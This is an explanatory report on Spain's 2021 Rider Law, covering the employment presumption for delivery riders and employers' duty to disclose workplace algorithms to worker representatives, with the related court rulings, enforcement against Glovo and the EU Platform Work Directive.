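# Spain's 2021 Rider Law and algorithmic transparency at work under Pedro Sánchez's government

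## What the Rider Law says and how it was agreed

Spain's Rider Law (Ley Rider) consists of two amendments to the Workers' Statute, the country's basic employment law. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez's coalition government adopted them in 2021. The first treats couriers who deliver goods for a digital platform as employees unless the company proves otherwise. The second requires employers in any sector to tell workers' representatives how their algorithms operate if those algorithms affect working conditions. Yolanda Díaz, the labour minister, led the work on both.

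Spain was the first country in the European Union to legislate a presumption of employment for delivery riders, as Sanz de Miguel notes in a study of irregular work in the sector. In *Spain's platform workers win algorithm transparency*, the labour lawyer Aranguiz (2021) argues that the previous year's court rulings had already made employment status a foregone conclusion, and that the ground-breaking part of the law was the duty to make algorithms transparent. The European Trade Union Confederation urged the EU to follow Spain's example, and the Spanish government included the reform in the post-pandemic recovery plan it submitted to the European Commission.

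Both amendments deal with algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, schedule, rate, pay or dismiss workers, or to help managers do so. Delivery apps are the clearest example. The software offers each order to a rider who is logged in, often the one nearest the restaurant. The company may program it to raise the fee when it rains, turn customers' ratings into a score, give riders with high scores first pick of the busiest hours, and shut others out of the app. Riders have no foreman giving them instructions and may be free to decline any job, but if they don't know how the score works, they can't tell what the consequences of declining will be.

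In a Spanish company, the natural body to ask about such things is the works council, which employees elect to represent them. Smaller workplaces elect staff delegates instead, and unions may also have delegates. The two amendments are connected because freelancers do not vote in these elections, so a rider has to count as an employee before a works council can ask questions on the rider's behalf.

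### The Supreme Court's ruling

Delivery companies had signed up most of their riders as freelancers. The Labour Inspectorate, which checks compliance with employment law, regarded many of them as falsely self-employed, meaning that they were legally employees. Lower courts issued contradictory judgments in its cases until 25 September 2020, when the Supreme Court held that a rider for the delivery company Glovo was an employee.

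Spanish law distinguishes employees from freelancers mainly by whether the company directs the worker and whether it takes the risks and proceeds of the work. The government set out the Court's reasoning on both points in the preamble to the decree-law that followed, the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Real Decreto-ley 9/2021, de 11 de mayo* (2021). The Court held that being under direction had never required absolute subordination. Under a 1979 ruling, the worker only had to be placed within the company's organisation and discipline. Technology had since introduced digital means of control, and the Civil Code requires courts to interpret rules in the light of the social reality of their time. A company that bears the risk, keeps the proceeds and coordinates or penalises the work may therefore be an employer even if it exercises its powers indirectly, through an algorithm.

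This had precedents. Todolí Signes (2021), in *Cambios normativos en la digitalización del trabajo*, lists earlier Supreme Court rulings that treated cleaners, translators and dubbing artists as employees although they chose their own hours or could turn work down. In his view, a statute may be justified even though the courts had already decided riders' status, because companies kept changing their contracts and operations to escape employment law, and riders across the sector remained freelancers.

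### What the negotiators dropped

The ministry opened talks in October 2020 with the two largest union confederations, CCOO and UGT, and with the employers' federations CEOE and CEPYME, which represents small and medium-sized firms. Its first draft was titled "bill against the flight from labour law through new technologies". Todolí Signes describes early versions that covered digital platforms of every kind. *La “ley riders”* (Pérez Guerrero, 2021), which had to rely on press reports and public statements, mentions delivery and services in private homes, with ride-hailing drivers apparently left out.

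The clause on algorithms went through three versions. The government never published the drafts, so Pérez Amorós (2021) pieced them together from indirect sources in *¿Quién vigila al algoritmo?* and warned that there could be errors. The ministry added the first version at the unions' request. It would have required companies to give workers' representatives all information on the parameters and decision rules of algorithms that might affect working conditions or employment, every quarter and in a "clear and exhaustive" form.

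By 20 January 2021 the ministry had narrowed its plans to delivery riders and algorithms, and it proposed a different mechanism. Article 64.5(f) of the Workers' Statute already gave works councils a say when a company introduces systems for organising and monitoring work, setting bonuses or evaluating jobs. The ministry wanted to specify that these systems included those based on mathematical calculations or algorithms. The change would have given works councils the right to be consulted about them and to issue a report before the employer carried out its decision.

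The third version, which became law, moved the clause to Article 64.4, which gives only a right to receive information. It dropped the quarterly deadline, the words "clear and exhaustive", consultation, the prior report and a compulsory register. Pérez Amorós describes this as a register of algorithms and Todolí Signes as a public register of digital platforms, so its exact purpose remains uncertain. The final wording does cover somewhat more subject matter than the first draft, adding "instructions", artificial intelligence systems and profiling.

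The parties reached agreement on 10 March 2021. Molina Navarrete (2021) called it a "tormented" minimum deal. According to Baylos Grau's *Una breve nota sobre la ley española de la laboralidad* (2021), the unions thought it fell short, while CEOE defended signing it as a matter of fair competition, because some delivery companies already employed their riders and were being undercut by rivals that used false freelancers. The platforms' own association opposed the deal, and Glovo announced that it would leave CEOE.

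Two months of internal procedure followed. Baylos Grau reports that the platforms lobbied the government's economic ministries to qualify the agreement through the preamble, but failed. They may have partly succeeded. Pérez Amorós noticed that the final preamble contains a passage on respect for industrial and commercial secrets which, as far as he could establish, had not appeared in the same terms in earlier drafts. The passage did not change the operative clauses, but companies could cite it.

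The government issued the text on 11 May as a royal decree-law, a measure with the force of law that it can use in urgent cases and that Congress must then ratify. It justified the urgency by citing the volume of litigation and the need for equal treatment between traditional companies and those that manage by algorithm. The decree-law took effect on 12 August, giving companies three months to adapt.

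Congress meanwhile handled the text as an ordinary bill. Four parliamentary groups tabled 25 amendments, several of which would have rewritten the algorithm clause (Congreso de los Diputados, *Enmiendas e índice de enmiendas al articulado*, 2021). The Catalan party PDeCAT wanted the clause to cover only the data that feed an algorithm, not the algorithm itself. The left-wing Más País proposed a similar limit, together with independent audits. The conservative People's Party wanted companies to report only on their measures against bias. None of these changes passed, and the law that replaced the decree-law kept the exact May wording of both provisions (Boletín Oficial del Estado, *Ley 12/2021, de 28 de septiembre*, 2021).

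Díaz's ministry ran the talks and wrote the drafts, and she formally proposed the decree-law to the Council of Ministers. Aranguiz reports that, after the deal was reached, Díaz said transparency would make it possible to neutralise algorithmic punishments, performance penalties and bias. In an undated release from the Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social, she repeated the phrase in the title of the first draft, saying that digitalisation and artificial intelligence must not become a flight from labour law. She gave the example of Amazon, which she said used algorithms to justify dismissals.

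The record of how the law was made shows little of what Sánchez thought about algorithms at work. He signed both the decree-law and the September law as prime minister, but neither text quotes him. The preambles give the government's collective case, on a proposal from Díaz, so they are poor evidence of Sánchez's personal views.

### The presumption of employment

Of the law's two changes, the one that gave it its name added a twenty-third additional provision to the end of the Workers' Statute. The provision applies to people who are paid to deliver or distribute "any consumer product or merchandise", so it covers parcel couriers as well as those delivering pizzas. People who clean flats or drive passengers through an app are not covered and have to rely on the general rules.

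The company must exercise an employer's powers of organisation, direction and control through a digital platform, by algorithmic management of the service or of the working conditions. It may exercise them "directly, indirectly or implicitly". These adverbs matter because the platforms' main defence in court had been that riders chose their hours and could refuse orders. The government explained in the preamble that the wording covers cases where a rider's freedom is only apparent, because using it affects their job, volume of work or other conditions.

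Todolí Signes argues that an app that assigns orders exercises direction even if the rider may refuse them. A rule that gives the job to the nearest rider is, in his view, still the company's rule, however neutral it looks. Even if customers could choose their courier from a list, the platform would have decided to offer the list, ranked the names and selected what customers see.

The provision refers to Article 8.1, which already contained a general presumption of employment, and Article 1.3, which lists kinds of work outside the Statute, including that of hauliers who have their own transport licence and vehicle. The new presumption leaves those exclusions unchanged. Todolí Signes reads it as placing the burden of proof on the company without changing the definition of an employee.

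As the courts had applied Article 8.1, a worker needed to show little more than paid service for the company before the burden of proof shifted. The new provision appears to require more, namely delivery work, an employer's control and an algorithm. Néstor Rego, the deputy of the Galician nationalist party BNG, objected in Congress that a law meant to protect riders was putting obstacles in their way, and proposed declaring them employees outright. Todolí Signes traces the wording to the negotiations. Employers wanted a presumption, which a company can rebut, while unions wanted a declaration that anyone who met certain conditions was an employee. The text combines the two, so some labour lawyers read it as a "full" presumption. Todolí Signes considers it rebuttable, but expects that a company whose riders meet the conditions will find it hard to argue that they work independently.

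The provision also does not require the platform itself to employ the riders. A platform may still subcontract its deliveries to a company that employs them, subject to the ordinary rules against the illegal supply of labour.

### The duty to inform about algorithms

The second change, Article 64.4(d), gives the works council the right to be informed by the company of the "parameters, rules and instructions" behind algorithms or artificial intelligence systems that affect decisions which may influence working conditions or a person's chances of getting and keeping a job. The clause expressly includes profiling, which in EU data protection law means the automated use of personal data to assess, for example, someone's performance, reliability or behaviour. Aranguiz, writing before the decree-law appeared, described a duty on digital platforms, but the enacted text is not limited to them. It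 applies as much to a bank that filters job applications by software as to Glovo.

The Spanish duty applies even when software only informs a decision, such as when a manager consults a score before deciding whom to promote. Todolí Signes compares this with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which protects individuals against decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The Spanish duty therefore covers many more situations, but it only entitles the works council to information, whereas Article 22 lets individuals demand human intervention and contest the outcome.

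The clause names only the works council as recipient of the information. Pérez Amorós argues that staff delegates and union representatives in the company have the same right, which fits the general structure of the Statute. The clause makes no provision for the many small firms without representatives, and he suggests that sectoral collective agreements should fill this gap.

The law is almost as vague about timing. Article 64.4 requires companies to provide information at whatever intervals are appropriate in each case, with no minimum frequency and no express duty to report each software change. The new clause does not prescribe a format either, though Pérez Amorós thinks an oral explanation would hardly be enough. Baylos Grau points to a general rule in Article 64.6, under which companies must inform representatives at a time, in a manner and with content that allow them to examine the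 matter properly. This rule is probably the best argument for a demanding interpretation, since a list of variables without explanation would give a works council very little to examine.

The clause is least clear about how detailed the explanation must be. It does not expressly require a company to disclose what it uses an algorithm for, although Todolí Signes argues that parameters are meaningless without that context. He finds no basis in the clause for demanding the reasons for individual decisions after they are made, or an account of the data used to train a system. A works council might therefore learn that a scheduling program considers punctuality and customer ratings, but still be unable to check whether it had treated one employee unfairly or been trained on biased records. The clause does not mention source code either. Pérez Guerrero interprets the right as covering the criteria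 that lead to a decision, but not the formula, which intellectual property law may protect.

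## Arguments over what employers should have to reveal

Works councils and unions negotiate over pay, hours and promotion. When a program calculates a bonus or ranks candidates for promotion, representatives who see only the result can complain about it but can't propose changes to the rule that produced it. The government's case for disclosure starts from this problem. *Algoritmos e inteligencia artificial frente a libertad sindical* (López Cumbre, 2025) quotes the preamble to the September 2021 law, where the government wrote that algorithms were affecting every aspect of working conditions and that these changes were happening outside the traditional channels of worker participation.

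The Labour Ministry took the argument further in May 2022 with a practical guide by a committee of experts. In *Información algorítmica en el ámbito laboral*, Galdon Clavell, Ginès i Fabrellas and colleagues (2022) argue that because collective agreements already cover pay, hours and promotion, they should also cover the algorithms that affect these. They add that employees and job applicants may not know that software made a decision about them. Their model is the agreement the delivery company Just Eat signed with the unions CCOO and UGT in December 2021. It guarantees human supervision of algorithms, bans the use of data such as sex or nationality that could lead to discrimination, and lets workers' representatives ask to question the person who supervises the algorithm.

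Gualda (2026), CCOO's head of legal studies, puts more weight on employers' power. *Transparencia algorítmica y control democrático del poder tecnológico en la empresa* describes a new kind of employer authority that is "opaque, technical and mediated by data". Gualda therefore argues that representatives need information good enough to check and contest a decision. In his view, disclosure also doesn't make a system lawful, so a company could fully explain a discriminatory program and still be breaking the law.

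The delivery platforms' association objected in 2021 that making platforms hand over their algorithms would harm Spain's digital economy and infringe industrial property and the freedom to run a business. This is a serious concern for a company whose main asset is its method of matching orders, couriers and restaurants, since a rival that learned the method could copy it. The law weakens the objection by requiring companies to disclose only the algorithm's parameters, rules and instructions, not the algorithm itself. But those details may still be commercially sensitive.

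López Cumbre, a professor of labour law at the University of Cantabria and academic adviser to the law firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo, makes a more fundamental objection. Article 64 of the Workers' Statute lists matters on which a company must inform its works council. She argues that an algorithm does not belong on that list because it is the tool with which the company organises all the other matters, and employers are free to choose their tools. She calls it a modern form of the employer's power to run the business. She accepts that other fundamental rights limit that power, as they limit any freedom, but says it also needs room to expand. For now, she thinks only collective agreements and the courts can balance the two.

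This is hard to defend as a reading of the current law, because Article 64.4(d) expressly mentions algorithms. It is more convincing as a reason to interpret the clause narrowly. López Cumbre notes that companies taken to court usually reply that they are following the same procedure as always with more sophisticated technology. If a spreadsheet now draws up the rota by seniority, as a manager used to, it isn't obvious that representatives have lost anything.

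Lawyers who support the duty also worry about its boundary. Beltran de Heredia Ruiz, in *Nadie da duros a cuatro pesetas*, observes that the law does not define an algorithm and that even an Excel formula might qualify. He expects the courts to decide what counts, though he would prefer collective agreements to do so. He welcomes the clause as simple and ambitious, but doubts that disclosure alone will achieve much. Few companies write their own software, and intellectual property law or the 2019 Trade Secrets Act may protect the products they buy. Even if representatives obtain the information, they may not understand it, and he writes that unintelligible information is as opaque as silence. He suggests that handing over raw technical material should perhaps count as a breach of the law.

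Beltran de Heredia Ruiz thinks employers should have to find out what they are buying. Where nobody can readily explain how a program reaches its results, he thinks an audit may be the only way to comply. Audits could be expensive, but he hopes the cost would push software companies to supply something like the leaflet that comes with a medicine.

### How much detail is enough

The ministry's guide covers many of the questions that the clause leaves open. Under the guide, an employer should first identify each system, the decisions it affects, the product and its supplier, and any changes the employer has made to it. The employer should also state whether the system keeps learning, whether it is a "black box" whose workings cannot readily be known, and whether a qualified person has the authority to depart from its results.

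The next part of the list covers how the system works. Galdon Clavell and colleagues use "variables" for the facts a program considers, such as an applicant's experience and education, and "parameters" for the relative weight of each, such as 40% for experience and 20% for education. "Rules and instructions" are the programmed or learned steps that lead from these to a decision. The employer must explain all this in terms that people without technical training can follow. It must also describe the possible consequences for employees and tell their representatives how the system affects equality between women and men.

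The guide goes beyond what a cautious employer would find in Article 64.4(d) by including training data, their quality and the patterns found in them, on the ground that data shape a system's "instructions". Todolí Signes, who co-wrote the guide with four others, had earlier found no basis in the clause for demanding an account of training data. Beltran de Heredia Ruiz reaches the same result as the guide through the word "parameters", which in ordinary Spanish can mean the data needed to assess a situation. He also makes a stronger, practical argument that a neutral program can still produce biased results if an employer trains it on biased records.

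The guide also combines two separate rights. It takes much of its list from the Spanish Data Protection Agency's advice on the General Data Protection Regulation, which gives individuals a right to information, and applies the same list to works councils. This lets employers prepare one document, but a company could argue in court that the two rights differ in content. The guide is the ministry's advice and does not bind judges.

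Galdon Clavell and colleagues want companies to inform representatives before using an algorithm and again whenever they change a variable, a weight or any other feature. A program that learns continuously may change too often for this to work. Beltran de Heredia Ruiz accepts that real-time reporting may be impossible, but thinks companies should provide information about such systems much more often.

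The guide also partly restores the consultation that the negotiators had dropped, because Galdon Clavell and colleagues find a duty to consult in the older Article 64.5. They see no general duty to negotiate, but an employer must negotiate over an algorithm if it uses one in a procedure that already requires negotiation, such as selecting employees for a collective dismissal.

An invented example shows how far this information would take a works council. Suppose a supermarket chain uses software to offer its better-paid Sunday shifts. The program considers two variables for each employee over the previous 12 weeks: the percentage of shifts started on time, and the percentage of short-notice shifts accepted. It calculates:

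score = 0.6 × punctuality + 0.4 × acceptance

The parameters are the weights, 60% and 40%. The rules and instructions cover everything else: leaving out anyone who has not had enough rest since their last shift, ignoring offers made during sick leave, ranking the remaining employees by score, and offering the shift to the top scorer, then to the next if that person declines.

In a hypothetical company, a rider's score depends 60% on punctuality and 40% on accepting short-notice offers. Marta starts 95% of her shifts on time but accepts only 40% of these offers because she looks after a child, so she scores 73. Iván starts 85% on time and accepts 90% of offers, so he scores 87. If the works council knows the weights, it can calculate that Marta would reach only 76 even if she were never late, which is still below Iván's score. It can also calculate that changing the weights to 90% for punctuality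 and 10% for acceptance would put Marta ahead, with 89.5 to Iván's 85.5. The council could do neither calculation if the company disclosed the variables without their weights.

Now suppose the program mistakenly counts offers made during sick leave as refusals. Iván accepted 18 of the 20 offers he received while at work, but five more arrived while he was ill. The program records 18 acceptances out of 25, or 72%, and his score falls to 79.8. The works council could not discover the error from the written rules, which would still exclude sick leave. The council would need Iván's individual record or a way to test the program. The rules also wouldn't show that the clock at one entrance runs ten minutes fast and marks punctual people as late.

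The council might suspect some group effects, for example that the weight on short-notice shifts disadvantages women, who more often have caring duties. The guide supports a request for information on this point. But the council could not prove the disadvantage from the formula alone and would need the results for women and men.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues state that the law does not oblige companies to hand over source code. Gualda accepts that Article 64.4(d) does not mention source code, and he does not claim a standalone right to see it. But he argues that if the available documents do not allow representatives to reconstruct how a system reaches decisions or assess whether it is fair, the company must provide access to the code "or its functional equivalent", subject to the representatives' existing duty of confidentiality. He suggests limiting the commercial risk through measures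 such as inspection in a controlled setting, partial anonymisation, confidentiality agreements or equivalent technical documents.

Trade secrecy could therefore affect the form of access but could not rule out scrutiny altogether. Gualda also argues that a company may not decide for itself what counts as secret. The data protection agency, the Labour Inspectorate or a labour court would have to weigh the interests, and until then the company would have to give representatives at least a working explanation. He relies on two 2025 rulings, the EU Court of Justice's in Dun & Bradstreet and the Spanish Supreme Court's on BOSCO, a program that public authorities use to award electricity discounts. Neither case concerned a works council's rights against an employer, so his conclusion rests on analogy.

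The supermarket example supports Gualda's concern more than it supports a demand for code. An expert reading the code could find the sick-leave error but not the fast clock. Representatives could find the same error with a test copy of the program, by entering imaginary employees and comparing their scores. They would need no technical training, and the employer would not have to reveal the code. A test copy might also be easier to obtain, since an employer that licenses its software may have no access to the code.

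### Workplaces without representatives

None of this helps employees who have no representatives. Under Article 62 of the Workers' Statute, employees in a workplace with fewer than six staff cannot elect even a staff delegate, and many larger workplaces never hold an election.

These employees do have the narrower individual rights of the General Data Protection Regulation, which apply only when software decides without meaningful human involvement. Galdon Clavell and colleagues interpret this condition fairly generously. If a program picks the ten best applicants and rejects the rest, it has made an automated decision about those it rejected, even if a manager interviews the ten. Merely confirming the program's choice doesn't count as meaningful involvement either. But if the manager considers all the information and really decides, the individual right to an explanation does not apply.

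In September 2026 Díaz's ministry expanded what employers must tell individual employees, through a decree on employment contracts. The official gazette, the BOE, published the decree on 15 September, and it took effect on 5 October. The decree belatedly implements part of a 2019 EU directive on transparent and predictable working conditions, and replaces 1998 rules on what a company must tell new employees in writing. In the preamble to the BOE's *Real Decreto 723/2026, de 9 de septiembre* (2026), the government highlights as new the duty to inform employees "in certain situations" about the existence of algorithmic or automated decision-making systems.

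Civio's *Trabajo amplía la información que las empresas están obligadas a entregar* (2026) lists the decisions the duty covers: the length of the working day, the allocation of tasks, pay, career progression and dismissal. The duty applies whether or not a company has a works council. The decree also requires employers to report changes to the information they have given. It leaves their other duties under employment law intact, so it supplements Article 64.4(d).

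Accounts differ on how much employees will learn. Civio, like the preamble, refers to whether such systems exist. Canales (2026), in *Si un algoritmo decide sobre tu trabajo, la empresa tendrá que explicarlo*, describes a duty to explain them, while Otero (2026), in *La IA entra en el contrato laboral*, describes a duty to tell employees how the algorithm affects them. Depending on which account is right, Marta in the supermarket example might learn only that software allocates Sunday shifts, or she might learn that refusing short-notice work lowers her score.

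The government bases the duty partly on the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, including Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions involving high-risk systems. That supports a demanding interpretation, but the preamble summarises the duty only as disclosing that the systems exist. Even with a full explanation, Marta would be in a weaker position than a works council. She could see how the rule affects her, but would have little chance of comparing her treatment with her colleagues' and could not bargain for them.

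Criticism of the decree has centred on its burden on companies. Libre Mercado's *Algoritmos, papeleo y restricciones* (2026), published on the day the cabinet was due to approve the decree, presented it as a further tightening of labour regulation. The outlet also objected that the decree might apply to existing contracts, and pointed out that Spain was four years late with the directive and already facing EU infringement proceedings. It criticised the whole package, including new limits on probation periods, and made no separate argument against telling employees about algorithms.

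The ministry extended the period before the decree took effect to 20 days to give companies more time, according to Olías (2026) in *Las empresas deberán revelar a los trabajadores si usan algoritmos*. The decree also provides for a model information document, which Civio reported that the government had to publish by the same deadline. A standard form should keep costs down for small firms, although it could also encourage them to fill it in without explaining anything.

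### The challenge to the decree-law

Opponents also questioned whether the government should have introduced the information duty by decree. Deputies from the People's Party and the far-right Vox challenged the May 2021 decree-law before the Constitutional Court. Article 86 of the Constitution allows decree-laws only in cases of "extraordinary and urgent need". Under the Court's established test, the government must give explicit and reasonable grounds for the urgency and adopt measures connected to the situation it describes.

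One complaint was that a general duty on employers did not belong in a law about riders. This was a stronger argument against the algorithm clause than against the presumption of employment. The government had two grounds for urgency. One was the litigation over riders, which had little to do with a bank's software for screening job applicants. The other was equal treatment between companies, which was a wider concern but also came mainly from the dispute over delivery platforms. The government could reply that the Supreme Court had found Glovo's control over its riders partly in its algorithm, so a law on their employment rights would be incomplete without some way to examine such control.

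The Constitutional Court dismissed the challenges in 2023, accepting that the government had sufficiently justified its use of a decree-law. The Court gives governments considerable latitude in judging urgency. Its ruling did not settle how much an employer must disclose or when trade secrecy may limit disclosure. The ruling also mattered less for the clause's future because the decree-law had already been replaced by an ordinary law, which needed no emergency to justify it.

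## How the Rider Law has been enforced

The clearest test of the information duty so far came on 4 July 2025, when the National Court, which hears labour disputes that extend beyond one region, ruled that a telemarketing company had acted unlawfully by refusing to tell a union how its scheduling software worked. Bonnet Parejo (2025) identifies the company as Foundever Spain in *El principio de transparencia algorítmica en el Derecho público español*.

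### The Foundever ruling

One of the company's witnesses testified that staff enter the expected workload into the software, which calculates how many people the company needs each day and allocates days off with a mathematical formula. The company had used the software since 2024, and also applied it to the rest periods of people on rotating shifts.

The law firm Pérez-Llorca (2025) traces the dispute to 27 June 2024, when branches of the union CGT at three workplaces asked about any algorithms or automated decision systems that might affect staff. The company did not reply. CGT asked again on 11 July, and four days later the company said that it used no such systems, "much less" artificial intelligence. The union repeated its request in March 2025 and then sued. It asked the court to find a breach of freedom of association, declare the company's silence unlawful, order immediate disclosure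 and award compensation.

Because CGT alleged a breach of a fundamental right, it first had to produce facts pointing to a breach, not just suspicion. The company then had to prove that it had an objective and reasonable justification. CGT drew its facts from two earlier lawsuits against the same company. In a 2021 case, the company itself had argued that a computer system distributed days off. In November 2024, the National Court had found that an algorithm assigned shifts according to clients' needs and employees' working-time arrangements. The witness then confirmed that the tool existed. López Cumbre points to another rule that helps unions. The company has to show that it handed over the information, because nobody can prove that they did not receive something.

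CGT was lucky to have this evidence. If a company had never gone to court over its rotas, its union might suspect that software drew them up but have no way to show it. The September 2026 decree on employment contracts may help, because a company that has told its employees in writing about such a system can hardly deny to their union that it uses one.

The court treated the refusal as a breach of freedom of association because Spanish courts interpret that freedom as covering union activity inside companies as well as the right to join a union. The Constitutional Court held in 2005 that the flow of information between a union and workers was the basis of participation. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that the freedom includes a right to "passive information", meaning the information that the law obliges a company to give the union. Article 64.4(d) creates such an obligation. The National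 Court also confirmed that union delegates hold this right, although the clause mentions only the works council.

The judges ordered the company to hand over the information and compensate CGT. Their decision also addresses uncertainty about what counts as an algorithm. They applied the duty to a tool that the company's witness described as a mathematical formula, so an employer can't avoid the duty by showing that its software is simple.

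The ruling gives less guidance on how much an employer must reveal, because the parties disputed whether an algorithm existed. A company that admits to having one could still explain little about how it works. Pérez-Llorca expects more problems with trade secrets where companies develop their own software.

### What a refusal costs

López Cumbre puts the compensation at €6,500 and Pérez-Llorca at €6,250. Both say that CGT received everything it claimed and that the court based the sum on the scale of fines for employers. Breaching representatives' information rights is a serious offence, with fines of €751 to €1,500 in the lowest band, €1,501 to €3,750 in the middle and €3,751 to €7,500 at the top. The court justified a sum in the top band by citing the size of the workforce and saying that the company had, "in a certain way", departed from the truth to avoid disclosure.

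Spanish law requires such compensation to deter as well as to repair the harm, but this sum seems unlikely to deter a large employer. CGT waited 53 weeks from its first request to the ruling, so the award cost the company roughly €120 per week of delay. The maximum fine equals about five and a half months of the 2025 minimum wage for one employee. Even if the Labour Inspectorate had added that fine, the total would have been about €14,000, probably less than the company's legal costs.

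The court's order matters more than the damages. A company that loses has to disclose the information, and if it refuses again, the courts can set a higher award based on the repetition and length of the breach. A finding that an employer violated a fundamental right is also embarrassing, particularly if the employer had denied having the software. But this pressure works only if a union is willing to go to court.

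Heavier penalties may come from the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of annual turnover for breaches involving high-risk systems, as Bonnet Parejo notes. These systems include AI used to allocate tasks and to monitor or evaluate workers. The labour law scholar Nogueira Guastavino argues that the authorities could impose these fines on top of the ordinary labour ones, according to de la Iglesia Aza's *El control del poder del algoritmo* (2025). The obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to MindLounge's *¿El algoritmo como jefe?* (2026). The fines may not apply to a simple formula for days off, which Article 64.4(d) covers but which may not count as artificial intelligence.

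### How often representatives get an answer

Court cases on the transparency duty are rare. De la Iglesia Aza searched Spanish legal databases for "transparency" and "algorithm" and found very few rulings, apart from those on riders' employment status. One of the few, from the High Court of Galicia in May 2023, concerned discrimination rather than disclosure. A publicly owned company normally chose whom to promote using a program that scored employees' skills. The program selected a woman who worked full-time on union duties, but managers passed her over because of those duties. The court held that they had discriminated against her by departing from the program's result without good cause. The case shows one practical use of transparency, since an employee who doesn't know whom the software chose cannot object when managers override it.

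There have been few rulings, probably because few worker representatives ask about the software companies use to manage staff, or because they give up when the company refuses to answer. Widespread compliance is a less likely explanation, given how common the software is. MindLounge cites an OECD survey in which 78% of Spanish firms used at least one tool to automate some of the work of managers. The figure is based on middle managers' answers and includes ordinary scheduling programs, so it is weak evidence of how many firms use anything sophisticated. But Article 64.4(d) may well cover many of these ordinary programs. If even a modest share of works councils had asked about them and been refused, there would probably be more than a handful of cases.

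The state does little to enforce disclosure. In its strategic plan for 2025 to 2027, the Labour Inspectorate promised to pay "special attention" to discriminatory bias in companies whose decisions depend on or are influenced by artificial intelligence. It may call on other public bodies with technical expertise. De la Iglesia Aza criticises the plan for not specifying the technical means or procedures, which in her view makes it little more than a declaration of intent. The commitment also concerns bias rather than disclosure, which a works council needs an inspector to enforce when a company has not replied to it.

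Unions have tried to prepare their representatives. In 2026, CCOO expanded its guide for representatives with a legal study of the right to information and what to do when a company refuses to provide it. CCOO's *Guía para la intervención sindical* (2026) attributes the difficulty of intervening to how complex AI systems are, how fast they develop and how opaquely companies introduce them.

A collective agreement can spare representatives some of this work by settling the procedure in advance. Just Eat could agree to such a procedure because its riders were employees. Its agreement of December 2021 set up a joint committee on algorithms, through which the company passes on relevant information. Representatives also have the right to ask to question the person who supervises the algorithm, so they have a regular meeting and someone who should know the answers. CGT had neither at the call centre,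 and spent months establishing that there was something to discuss.

### Deliveroo, Uber Eats and Glovo

The other large platforms took longer to give their riders employee status, or never did. Deliveroo left Spain after consulting its employees. It announced on 18 November 2021 that it would stop operating there from 29 November, according to infoLibre's *Cinco años de la 'ley rider' que nació para ordenar el trabajo* (2026).

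Uber Eats said on 9 August 2021, three days before the law took effect, that it would subcontract deliveries to other companies' fleets, which the law allows. The riders became employees of the fleet companies, with the right to elect representatives, but Uber Eats still ran the app. If a works council at a fleet company asked about the algorithm, its employer might know little more than the riders did. Article 64.4(d) does not specify what should happen in that case.

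Glovo, the market leader, kept most of its riders as freelancers. It hired about 2,000 people to deliver supermarket orders and changed the app for the rest, who no longer had to book their hours and could raise or lower their fees within limits. The company argued that these changes made the riders independent. Uber Eats complained to Díaz in March 2022 that Glovo was gaining an unfair advantage, and resumed using freelancers later that year.

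The Labour Inspectorate has pursued Glovo for false self-employment on a far larger scale than it has ever enforced the information duty. The Labour Ministry announced penalties of €79 million relating to some 10,600 riders in September 2022, and another €57 million, mainly over riders in Madrid, in January 2023. Glovo said it would appeal. The first sum averages roughly €7,500 per rider, which is also the maximum fine for withholding information from worker representatives. But an employer commits a separate offence for each worker it fails to register, while withholding information from a works council counts as one offence however many people the algorithm manages.

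These sums did not immediately lead Glovo to change its model. In December 2022 parliament amended the Criminal Code so that employers who persist in using false freelancers after an official order or penalty can face up to six years in prison. Prosecutors in Barcelona opened a case, and Glovo's co-founder and chief executive, Oscar Pierre, appeared before a judge there as a suspect on 3 December 2024. The day before, Glovo had announced that it would employ its riders throughout Spain. Its German owner, Delivery Hero, said the change would reduce legal uncertainty and expected it to cost around €100 million in 2025. Glovo made the switch that year.

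The timing suggests that the threat of prison achieved what fines had not, although the unpaid bills were also mounting and the EU had just adopted its own rules on platform work. In *Cronología de cinco años de la 'Ley Rider'*, Olías (2026) concludes that the presumption of employment has notably limited abuses, after years of penalties and threats of prison for executives. The delay also limited the effect of the law's transparency rules, because for nearly four years most riders at the country's leading delivery platform had no works council that could ask how its algorithm worked, even though delivery apps were the reason the government had legislated.

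### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, would fill several of these gaps. It applies to all work organised through digital platforms, including cleaning and passenger transport, which the Rider Law's presumption does not cover. Like the Rider Law, it presumes employment where the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls the worker, but each country decides which facts count.

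Its rules on algorithms go further than Article 64.4(d), and some of them protect people who remain freelancers. MindLounge summarises the main ones:

- A platform must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or take decisions about them, by their first day of work, before any change and whenever they ask.
- It may not process data on their emotional state or private conversations, collect data while they are off duty, or try to predict whether they will join a union or go on strike.
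- It must assess the effects of these systems at least every two years, with the participation of workers' representatives.
- A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. The worker can demand an explanation and a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.

If an app blocks a rider's account after a run of late deliveries, Spain's Article 64.4(d) lets the works council learn that lateness counts and how heavily. Labour lawyers could not find a right to an explanation of individual cases in that article. The directive lets the rider find out why the platform blocked the account and have someone reconsider the decision.

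The directive also provides for consultation, which Spain's negotiators dropped in 2021. Workers' representatives may choose an expert to help them examine a system, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the reasonable cost. This addresses the objection that representatives would not understand the information they received. Another article requires member states to give people who work through subcontractors the same protection as those with a direct contract, which should help riders who work for fleets like those Uber Eats uses.

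The directive would not help the call-centre staff at Foundever, because it covers only platforms. The Spanish duty requires less but applies to every employer. In December 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution asking the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management for all workers. De la Iglesia Aza reports that Parliament wanted employers to consult staff before introducing or changing systems that affect pay, evaluation, tasks or working time.

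Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and Spain started late. Díaz began the process in early August 2026, while campaigning to lead the International Labour Organization, as El Plural's *Díaz trabaja para extender la ley Rider a todos los sectores* (2026) reported. Her ministry opened a public consultation on extending the Rider Law to all digital platforms, potentially including domestic services, according to RTVE's *Trabajo lanza una consulta pública para ampliar la aplicación de la Ley* (2026). This left four months for the consultation, a draft, negotiations and a vote. In 2020 and 2021, unions and employers took five months just to agree on a much narrower text.

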